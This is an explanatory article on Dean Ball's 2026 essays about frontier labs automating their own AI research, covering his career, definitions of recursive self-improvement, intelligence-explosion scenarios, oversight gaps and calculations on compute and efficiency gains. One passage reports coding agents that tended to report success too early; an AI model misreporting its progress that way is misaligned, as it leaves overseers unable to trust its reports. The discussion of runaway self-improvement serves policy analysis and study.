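# Dean Ball's "On Recursive Self-Improvement": the automation of AI research at frontier labs and what policymakers should do about it

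## Who Dean Ball is and what the two essays say

"On Recursive Self-Improvement" is a two-part essay on artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy by Dean W. Ball, an American writer and former White House adviser. He published it in February 2026 in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. The essay is about using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Ball writes mainly about the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs are automating their own work, almost entirely out of public view.

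### The two essays

Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* on 5 February 2026. He argues that America's frontier labs have begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering, and that the pace will pick up during 2026. He predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each lab will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers will be AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Ball does not claim to know whether progress will just run faster along familiar lines or the technology will change in kind. But he treats the automation as settled, and thinks the argument should be about how it happens.

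*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* followed on 12 February. It opens with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released the day Part I came out and that the company said had helped to build itself. Ball argues that the uncertainty about automated research is reason enough for policymakers to act, though narrowly. He opposes government safety standards for now because he doubts that officials could design good ones. New laws in California and New York require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither law provides for anyone to check that a lab follows its own plan. Ball wants private expert bodies to check this, under federal oversight.

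The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball was then a senior fellow, posted the openings of both essays on its own site. The Foundation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) states that the labs "will have begun" to automate their research, whereas the version in Ball's newsletter now reads "have begun". The Foundation's wording makes the opening sentence a forecast rather than a report. The newsletter's wording fits the rest of the essay better, since Ball goes on to say that in some important sense the automation is already happening. By March 2026, Part I was at the top of the newsletter's list of most popular posts.

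### Ball's career and interests

Ball graduated from Hamilton College with a history degree in 2014 and then worked at several policy institutes and foundations, much of the time on state and local government. According to his *Biography*, his writing career began at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, where he was a fellow in a project on AI and progress. From April to August 2025 he was a senior policy adviser on AI and other new technologies in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he was the main staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes industry influence in government, summarises the plan as a programme of federal deregulation, opposition to state AI laws, faster AI adoption across government and quicker construction of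 data centres. The group also reports that Ball strongly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large developers to test their models for safety and made them liable for harms the models caused. After leaving government he joined the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and continued writing *Hyperdimensional*.

So Ball is calling for outside checks on the labs despite a record of resisting AI regulation. He also had a stake in the kind of body he proposes, as he discloses at the end of Part II. He was affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI, and was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports outside audits of AI systems. He also advised, and owned a small share of, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that works on AI insurance. Earlier in the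 essay, he mentions that he was advising an organisation drafting a report on how California's new law, SB 53, was being put into practice.

Ball's biography also lists METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the groups he advises. Part II mentions METR as an example of the young verification field but does not list his advisory role, and the biography gives no start date for it.

The equity stake is most relevant to the argument, because one of Ball's suggestions is for an insurer to cover a lab's legal liability only if the lab passes verification. That arrangement would presumably benefit an AI insurer. Ball says he took these posts because of a long-standing interest in private governance, which he traces to the work of the scholar Gillian Hadfield.

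Four months after the essays, Ball moved to OpenAI, one of the companies they discuss. In his newsletter post *That Untravell'd World*, he announced that he would start on 6 July 2026 as Head of Strategic Futures. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) gives the same start date. It was published on 18 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball remains a nonresident senior fellow. OpenAI's website also uses his new title on *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture of his that the company published in November. In the lecture, he attacked the belief, common in the AI industry, that machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture from Harvard in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

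The Strategic Futures team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Ball's announcement lists the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, effects on the labour market, relations between labs and governments, and recursive self-improvement. The team works on legislative proposals and internal company rules. Ball says that nobody at OpenAI reviews his newsletter and that he would not have taken the job otherwise, although he accepts limits on subjects such as litigation and confidential plans.

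He said he was joining OpenAI because he could not get past abstract ideas about the labs from outside them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 podcast interview, he added that many of the important decisions will concern models that a lab uses internally before any public release. When an Axios reporter asked why he had picked OpenAI in particular, he pointed to the company's breakthroughs (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

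Readers may wonder whether Ball's move to OpenAI influenced the essays, especially since Part I describes OpenAI as the lab most transparent about its plans for automation. Ball says he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months when OpenAI approached him, but he doesn't say when that was. He wrote the February essays as a think-tank fellow with the interests listed above, and has been speaking as an OpenAI executive since July.

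### How a lab builds a model

Knowing what a lab's work involves helps in judging how much of it AI could take over. A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model is useless at first. Training is the process of finding better values for them.

The first and usually the longest stage is pretraining. The lab collects an enormous amount of text and computer code and has the model predict the next fragment of a passage. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about the world,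 but it does not yet follow instructions well.

Post-training turns it into something people can use. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a practice environment, such as a programming problem with an automatic test, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Somebody has to build the great many environments a lab needs.

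Most research happens before and around these stages. Because a full training run is expensive, researchers try out ideas on small models first. They might train two small models that differ only in the network's design or the mixture of data, compare the results, and keep the change if it seems likely to help at full size. All of this depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run across many chips, recovers when one of them fails, and delivers the finished model to customers.

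In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide this labour between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and practice environments. The division is rough, and Toner and colleagues warn that there is little data on what AI research consists of. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers from the labs, government and academia.

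At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for engineering. One lab employee there described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. Labs also used models on a huge scale to filter training data and grade answers, which had previously required human judgement. Another researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These are anecdotes, and the claimed time saving is only for well-chosen tasks, but they show that AI was used in several stages of model building, not just in writing code.

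Ball doubts that there is much of a distinction between science and engineering. Part I cites lab executives who have said for years that the distinction is false in practice, which is why OpenAI gives its researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of the Technical Staff". If most research is software engineering, models that code well can already take over much of it. But if choosing hypotheses and allocating computing power are separate skills, a lab could automate nearly all its coding and still have to wait for a few people to come up with ideas. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, does distinguish between the two in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*. He judged in May 2026 that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, and thought that models might become creative enough to replace human researchers if current trends continued.

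### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Ball uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the titles of both essays but does not define it in either. This matters because people use the phrase in different ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects the relevant terms from 28 publications. The earliest dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

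In its older sense, "recursive self-improvement" refers to a program that improves itself. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, defined a "seed AI" as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The same year, Steve Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself.

By 2026 people at the labs were using "recursive self-improvement" to mean something else. In June of that year Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Cunningham, reserved it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that no such system existed yet. Later that month Clark allowed for both this "maximalist" sense and a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

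Ball uses the term in something close to its prosaic sense. In the June interview he said that the field had been doing recursive self-improvement for a long time, with models helping to make better models since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He argued that any general-purpose technology can be applied to itself, so it would be surprising if AI could not. In the loop he has in mind, a model writes training code, cleans data or debugs a run, and the lab uses that work to train a new model, which then helps with the next one. The model does not rewrite its own weights, and every step involves people, budgets and chips. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, draws the same contrast in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, between the old idea of a self-improving "self" and a distributed research process in which automated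 workflows amplify human labour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also drew it in a June 2025 blog post reported by Fortune (2025). He called researchers' use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said that it was of course not the same as a system updating its own code by itself.

The broad definition makes it easy to accept that recursive self-improvement has begun, but a reader who has the older sense in mind may take this as a claim about runaway machines. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, made this point in a comment under Part II. The commenter estimated that present systems speed up research by less than 50% overall, because AI can do only some parts of it, and expected the explosion around the time of full automation, probably still some years off. Ball would partly agree. In the interview he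 said that he started by assuming a fairly smooth acceleration, perhaps like the one that followed the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), though he thought that even a 10% or 20% chance of a sudden leap would be enough to justify planning for one.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, supplied a finer scale in April 2026. In the passages that Cunningham reproduces, she asks what would happen to a field if all the people left. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep producing something without them. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without people. Ball's claim that labs "have begun" to automate their research does not require any of the three. It would be true of a lab where AI wrote nearly all the code but research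 would still stop if the staff left.

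## Ball's argument that automated research is near

Ball does not spend much of Part I arguing that automated research is coming. He asks readers to assume it, so that he can get on to what it might look like inside a lab. The assumption, he says, requires four beliefs:

- AI research and engineering consists largely of tasks such as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments for training and post-training, and building the interfaces through which people use the models.
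- A great deal of this work comes down to software engineering.
- AI models, though not yet geniuses, are reaching a high level of human competence.
- Lab leaders and staff are serious when they call automated research a near-term goal, and researchers are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes a large share of their code.

Ball finds all four reasonable. Defending them would take thousands of words on debates about AI capabilities that interested him in 2024 and that he now considers largely settled.

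How much Ball asks readers to accept varies from sentence to sentence. In one place he describes substantial automation as "a near-term possibility". A few lines later, he says the four beliefs imply that automated research "of some form or another will happen soon", which requires readers to accept very little. The essay's opening sentence makes a stronger claim, that the labs "have begun" automating research (or "will have begun", in the Foundation for American Innovation's repost).

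Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that observers still disagreed about whether the labs' use of AI was a sign that full automation was on its way or a mundane extension of existing software tools. A sceptic who sees only better tools could accept all four of Ball's beliefs. Ball can therefore fairly call it settled that labs use AI heavily in their research, but how far the automation would go was still an open question.

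### What the four beliefs rest on

Ball's argument depends most on his claim that AI research is mostly software engineering. Programming was what models did best in early 2026, and the claim lets him infer that models that are good programmers can be good researchers. In support, he writes that most research is a grinding search for small gains, such as a tweak to a model's architecture, a better dataset or faster tools for running a training job, all of which end up as code.

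Writing code may take up most of a researcher's hours without being the hard part of the research. Suppose a researcher spends four days programming an experiment and one afternoon deciding which experiment to run. If that decision determines whether the week's work is useful, automating the programming saves a lot of time, but the project still depends on the researcher.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expects agents to do well when there is a single number to improve, such as a model's error on text held back from training. But a model that scores better is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to track many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He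 also remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of model designs and settings but never changed his job. He thinks language models will do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

Ball could draw on his own experience to argue that the models were competent. In *Among the Agents* (2026), a newsletter post from January, he listed what he had done in a month with coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He had replicated three machine-learning papers and modified their methods for his own purposes. He had also run hundreds of experiments on language models that read text byte by byte, and built a model to predict American corn yields. Ball describes himself as a "humanities person" who learned to code young, so he would presumably have struggled to do this research alone. He believed that the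 agents met some definitions of "artificial general intelligence".

Ball reports in the same post that the agents were careless about the limits of outside services their code relied on, took on ambitious tasks with too much confidence, and tended to report success too early. He dealt with this by asking for a detailed plan before any work began and, for software projects, a list of features with a way to check each one. The competence he saw therefore depended partly on a supervisor who knew what a finished job looked like. Replication is also an easier test than original research, which has no published result to check the new code against.

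The weakest of the four beliefs is the one about what lab leaders and staff say. Labs raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, and outsiders can rarely check their statements. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, and notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Ball accepts what lab staff say about code in Part I, although he argues in Part II against trusting the labs blindly, at least on safety.

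Even an honest figure for the share of code tells us little about the share of research, because a small part of the work can matter more than its length suggests, as the researcher's afternoon did. This is probably a bigger problem than insincerity. In May 2026 Clark put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, a view he called reluctant. His company stands to gain from such expectations, but he based the estimate on public information, so other people can examine his reasoning.

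Ball's argument can also be made without the labs' testimony. Anyone can try the coding agents that the labs sell, as he did. If those agents are competent and much of AI research is programming, a lab could automate a good deal of that research. The testimony adds evidence that labs were already doing so on a large scale.

### The faster car and the flying car

Ball then uses a Bugatti to illustrate two ways that automation could turn out. A bystander sees one pass at 200 miles per hour and, a few minutes later, another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside the car, and 300 is close to the record for a conventional vehicle, but to the bystander both are just extremely fast. Ball thinks that AI progress could likewise speed up dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers really noticing, especially in the early stages, because it was already too fast for most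 people to follow. Pundits would complain that automated research was one more empty promise. He calls this bearish scenario "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology".

The prediction is plausible, but it makes the scenario hard to test from impressions alone. If AI seems to be improving about as quickly as before, there could have been a large acceleration that nobody noticed, or none at all. Telling which is true requires evidence such as consistent measurements of what models can do or access to a lab's internal records.

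In the other scenario, the second Bugatti has taught itself to fly. The people nominally driving it can explain what it did, but the achievement is not theirs. They steer it in the air with a joystick that the car built, and no human specified its parts in detail. The car then finds a way to cut its own price by 99%, to about the price of a Toyota Corolla. It is also working on a version that could leap 30,000 feet into the air in seconds and operate underwater, and it expects meaningful progress within a year.

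Ball admits that the metaphor is heavily stylised, but the joystick is a useful detail. People still hold the controls, but the machine designed them, and people rely on its explanation of how everything works. Ball returns to this worry more plainly in Part II, observing that no rules require anyone to test or explain AI systems that other AI systems have engineered.

The image conflates what the machine can do with who engineered it. A lab could hand nearly all its engineering to agents and still get only a faster car. Bystanders would see nothing new, but the people in charge would understand their own product less well than before, so the oversight problem could arise before the car can fly.

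### An imagined lab of 1,000 people

To show how automation might affect the pace of research, Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 research and engineering staff. Of these, 800 look for gains within the current paradigm (the established way of building large language models) and 200 investigate new ones. The numbers are only illustrative. All of them design experiments, run them, analyse the results and write them up, and a huge part of this work is programming. Ball starts from staff numbers because he thinks a shortage of talent holds labs back. As evidence, he points to the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars labs offer top researchers.

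Agents would give the 800 far more capacity to search, but what they would find depends on how much is left. Ball considers several outcomes. Efficiency gains could grow in step with the number of researchers, which he thinks is unlikely, or they could double, or improve by a fifth. Perhaps the human researchers were already finding most of the gains that were practical to use. In the most extreme case, automation only helps labs find sooner what people would have found anyway.

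The 200 could use agents to investigate unusual ideas much faster and more systematically. Ball says that judging the effect takes considerable speculation, because it depends on how good the researchers' ideas are and how many new directions remain in deep learning, the neural-network approach behind current AI. Some directions also need new data from the physical world. For instance, enough data on human perception might make it possible to train robots for all physical labour, but AI researchers could not automate collecting that data. Even so, Ball would find it strange if agents did not meaningfully help the search for new paradigms.

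Ball doesn't explicitly connect the lab to the Bugatti, but the two fit together fairly well. More efficiency gains from the 800 would produce a faster car, while a flying one would probably need a discovery by the 200. Ball describes the models of early 2026 as much better suited to the work of the 800, so his lab example supports the faster car more than the flying one.

### What models could not do, and whether it matters

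Ball concedes that the models of February 2026 had limits. They were unreliable at carrying out experiments over several days, though improving constantly, and they often failed altogether at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas. They tended not to produce the kind of insight that a brilliant human researcher might refine for months, recruit colleagues to work on, and persuade management to allocate computing power to. If compute stays scarce, people at the labs will also keep arguing over who gets it, and Ball thinks this politicking would be much harder to automate than coding.

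Ball replies that models may not need great insights. A brilliant researcher could have "an army of automated junior researchers" run countless variations on an idea and test it in ways previously impossible. He finds it hard to imagine that this would not transform the researcher's work.

This is a good answer to the shortage of hypotheses. If good ideas are rare and each takes months to test, faster testing gets more out of every idea and shows sooner which ones to drop. It helps less with the multi-day experiments, since the automated juniors would have to run them. It could also increase competition for compute, because every additional variation needs time on the chips, and a researcher with many automated juniors will ask for a bigger share.

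Lambert doubts that one person could keep an army busy. Three or four agents working on different parts of a problem are a large help to a researcher. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks every day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to go through a single worker, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

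1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose agents can split 80% of a research project among themselves and the human researcher has to do the other 20%. With 10 agents, each as fast as the researcher, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. With 100 it runs about 4.8 times as fast, and adding more agents can't make it run more than five times as fast.

Ball could answer that the researcher needs to supply only one idea because the agents would work out the variations themselves, which would reduce the human share of the job and raise the limit on how much the agents could do. But choosing variations worth running requires generating modest hypotheses, and he says models were worst at generating hypotheses. How far many junior-level agents can make up for the lack of insight therefore depends on whether they can generate modest hypotheses before they can generate major ones. That seems likely enough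 for routine variations on a known method, but much less certain for an idea that nobody has tried.

Lambert agrees with Ball that AI is automating engineering, and he expects it to take over basic model research and optimisation too, including some decisions about architecture. He thought 2026 would feel like a huge step. But he doubts that better optimisation will bring new paradigms any closer. In Ball's imagined lab, that would mean much more output from the 800 but little more from the 200. Lambert also expects people to keep control of the largest experiments, since labs are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI models working alone.

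Ball himself later gave a reason to expect limits. His spring 2026 newsletter essay, *2023*, argues that intelligence is not the bottleneck on all human progress. People usually learn how a complex system behaves by testing it, and no amount of intelligence can eliminate the time and money that experiments take. He borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of "computational irreducibility", which means that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to let them run. Ball's example is a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks even a superintelligent AI could not work out exactly where the rivers and lakes would be in 50 years any faster than nature could form them.

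Ball made this argument to rebut predictions that a superintelligent AI would take over the world, but it also applies to AI research. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a lab may have to train the large one to find out. A reader commented under the essay that predicting a planet's rivers is much harder than doing all the world's economically useful work. Speeding up a lab is also easier than that, because automated researchers can do it by running more experiments or choosing them better, without skipping any. Ball's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden leap than to a steady acceleration.

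### The shifting bearish case

Ball's worst case for automation is much weaker in the first essay than in the second. In Part I, his pessimistic cases include a 20% improvement in efficiency gains and no new gains. Even the second case speeds up research for a while, because a lab that finds a year's worth of improvements in three months moves faster until they run out. Ball does not say what would happen then. Yet he ends the same essay by promising "at least a step-change improvement" in the pace of progress.

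In Part II, published a week later, Ball now calls the step-change the bearish case "(yes, bearish)". He compares it to the arrival of reasoning models. Before them, he says, new models came out every six to nine months, and afterwards every three or four. A similar jump could bring noticeably better models every one to two months, although labs might not change the version number each time.

In Ball's most bullish case, an intelligence explosion, researchers suddenly solve problems such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its initial training. Models quickly become more reliable on long tasks, and many new types of model appear. The result is something that people might credibly call superintelligence, between a few months and a couple of years after automated research begins "in earnest". As the commenter from the AI Futures Project pointed out, that period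 does not start with the partial automation of early 2026. Ball thinks both extremes are real possibilities but something in between is most likely.

Ball gives no argument for dropping the weaker outcomes. The main new evidence in the second essay is the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's announcement was about how the model had helped its own developers. That is evidence of automation, which Part I had already assumed, but it doesn't show how much faster automation will make capabilities improve. Ball also expected enormous new data centres to open during 2026, and he drew on them in forecasting a record year. They are a good reason to expect rapid progress, but they would also make it harder to tell how much of that progress came from automation.

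The higher floor makes the case for new policy look stronger. Ball argues in Part II that the subject clearly matters to policymakers when even the conservative forecast is a step-change in an already fast-moving field. That argument would be much weaker if the conservative forecast were a 20% improvement in efficiency gains. His argument from uncertainty would still hold, since restoring the weaker outcomes from the first essay would only widen the range policymakers have to plan for.

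## Checking the numbers: efficiency gains, diminishing returns and compute

The outcomes Ball describes in Part I range from no new efficiency gains to ten times as many. They rest on a few figures for how quickly the benefits of extra computing power diminish and how much more a lab can do with its existing computing power by using better methods. Several of these figures are wrong or imprecise, and correcting them changes what his scenarios mean.

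### What ten times the compute buys

Ball gives the sceptics' side first. He writes in Hyperdimensional that a car needs more and more energy for each gain in speed, and that accelerating from 200 to 250 miles per hour takes about twice as much as accelerating from 100 to 150. That estimate is about right, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The ratio is (250² − 200²) / (150² − 100²), or 1.8, and air resistance makes the true figure higher.

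His claim about AI is further off. He says that "scaling laws" suggest an extra "nine" of reliability for every tenfold increase in resources, so that a model goes from 9% to 90%, then to 99%, then to 99.9%. Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The standard one, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, maps data and compute to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In simplified form:

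loss = *L* + *k* / compute^*a*

*L* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Every tenfold increase in compute would add a nine only if it cut errors to a tenth each time, which requires *a* = 1 and *L* = 0. Researchers find far smaller values of *a* for language models. If *a* is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the avoidable loss. Loss also doesn't translate directly into reliability at a task.

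Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who helped document scaling laws at OpenAI, gives a more typical example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. His numbers are illustrative, but measurements show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues find that this score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

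Ball's example of adding nines therefore greatly overstates what extra compute achieves, and his car analogy understates how steeply the requirements rise. The energy a car needs for each extra 50 miles per hour rises by a fixed amount, whereas each extra 20 percentage points in Amodei's example costs ten times as much as the last. Ball also calls the later gains minuscule, which isn't true of reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will complete the chain about 90% of the time. If scaling did add a nine for every tenfold increase in compute, that would support the optimists. But the sceptics are right that steady improvement requires compute to keep multiplying.

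### Where the 400% comes from

The optimists in Ball's essay reply that labs also keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. According to Ball, Amodei says individual labs improve efficiency by "something like 400%" a year. Ball probably got this from the DeepSeek essay, since it contains both the number and the term "compute multiplier".

Amodei uses "multiplier" to mean a saving in cost. With a 2x multiplier, a lab can spend $5 million instead of $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of coding tasks. Ball says a 4x multiplier produces a model "4 times better" from the same compute, but the model is only as good as one trained with four times the compute and no multiplier. In Amodei's example, that would raise the $10 million model's score from 40% to about 52%.

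Amodei's figure of 4x a year is a guess. He writes that his team estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper, that progress has probably sped up since, and that the number is now "maybe ~4x/year". He seems to include some hardware efficiency, which the 2020 figure left out, and he is describing the whole field. He also says that labs regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x, and very occasionally of 10x. These gains multiply, so a lab needs about eight gains of 1.2x, or two of 2x, to reach 4x.

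Independent estimates are similar but very uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed them in February 2026 in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The central estimates in the studies he collected range from 3x to 20x. Researchers usually infer these rates from a few public models whose training compute they can only estimate, and some methods produce absurd results, including one of 30,000x a year. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still used 3x, from a 2024 study. Amodei's 4x is therefore a reasonable figure for Ball to use, and may be too low.

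How the gains arise matters more to Ball's argument, because he wants to know what additional researchers could add to them. Ho points out that at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Another part comes from a few inventions that save more compute in larger models. In experiments that Ho discusses, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

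A lab that trains ever larger models gets those growing efficiency gains without inventing anything new, and automated researchers could not speed that up unless the lab also had more chips. But Gundlach's largest runs used about 10^18 operations, and the team extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because labs were scaling up. Researchers short of chips might look for different methods. If better data produced most of the gain, agents can help more directly by filtering text or building practice environments.

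### Doubling the pace gives 16x a year, not 8x

Ball gives 4000%, 800% and 480% as possible yearly gains once research is automated, and describes the 800% case as doubling the rate of improvement. Strictly, a 400% improvement is a fivefold increase, but he clearly means a factor of 4, so his three cases are factors of 40, 8 and 4.8.

But efficiency gains compound. If a lab achieves 4x in a year and then works twice as fast, it achieves 4x every six months, or 16x in a year. Comparing two rates of progress therefore means comparing their logarithms. For Ball's middle case, the new pace is log 8 / log 4, or 1.5 times the old one.

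| Ball's description | His yearly multiplier | Pace compared with 4x a year | Yearly multiplier if the pace rose as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the gains | 40 | 2.7 times | about 1 million |
| Double the gains | 8 | 1.5 times | 16 |
| 20% more | 4.8 | 1.13 times | 5.3 |

So Ball's most extreme case is milder than it looks. His 4000% figure assumes that gains grow in proportion to a tenfold increase in researchers, but a lab with a 40x multiplier is moving less than three times as fast as before.

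Even if software progress truly doubled in pace, overall AI progress would not, because part of it comes from labs buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown by 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Multiplying this by the efficiency gain gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about 18x a year if hardware contributes 4.5x and software 4x. If software progress doubled in pace, software would contribute 16x a year and the total would be 72x, which is about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. For overall progress to triple in pace, software would have to advance about five times as fast. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts put the chance of such a tripling by 2029 at 20%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8%.

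### More researchers, same chips

Even if many efficiency gains remain, ten times as many researchers may not find them ten times as fast, because they need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went mostly into experiments. If agents multiply the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

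Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula in which each input counts for less the more of it there is:

pace of progress ∝ labour^*b* × research compute^(1 − *b*)

A July 2026 note by METR (2026) offers a guess that the overall pace of research will double when researchers become around 3.5 times as productive. If compute is fixed, this makes *b* about 0.55. Ten times the labour would then multiply the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

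That is a large reduction, but 3.5 times the pace would still turn a 4x yearly efficiency gain into 128x, well above the 40x that Ball presents as an extreme case. His numbers therefore understate what a tenfold increase in research labour could do, at least at first, even if a lab bought no more chips.

Such an increase would be hard to achieve, though. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain would require AI help to be as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt puts the true figure near 1.6x, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. With *b* at 0.55, a 1.6x gain in labour speeds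 up research by only about 30%.

The formula also assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree, and nobody knows whether it can. A more general version lets this vary:

pace = (0.55 × labour^*r* + 0.45 × compute^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Labour and compute are measured relative to their starting levels. As *r* approaches zero, this formula becomes the earlier one. If *r* is −1, researchers can do little without more experiments, so ten times the labour only doubles the pace, and no amount of labour can raise it beyond 2.2 times its starting level. If *r* is 0.5, clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, and ten times the labour raises the pace to 4.8 times its starting level.

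In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and the results diverged. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

These calculations take an increase in labour as given. In recursive self-improvement, better methods also produce more or better automated researchers, which then find the next improvements. But the easiest improvements are usually found first, leaving harder ones for later. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

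Ho describes the usual test, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discussed in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. The test measures how much software efficiency grows when the total research effort so far doubles. The "returns to research" are 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

If AI does all the research at a lab with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets the lab run twice as many automated researchers. With returns of 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes the same time. With returns of 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so it takes about 71% as long and progress accelerates. With returns of 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long, so progress slows. Full automation is therefore not enough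 for an intelligence explosion. Ho reports that estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1.

This simple version leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for those chips one of the strongest objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones.

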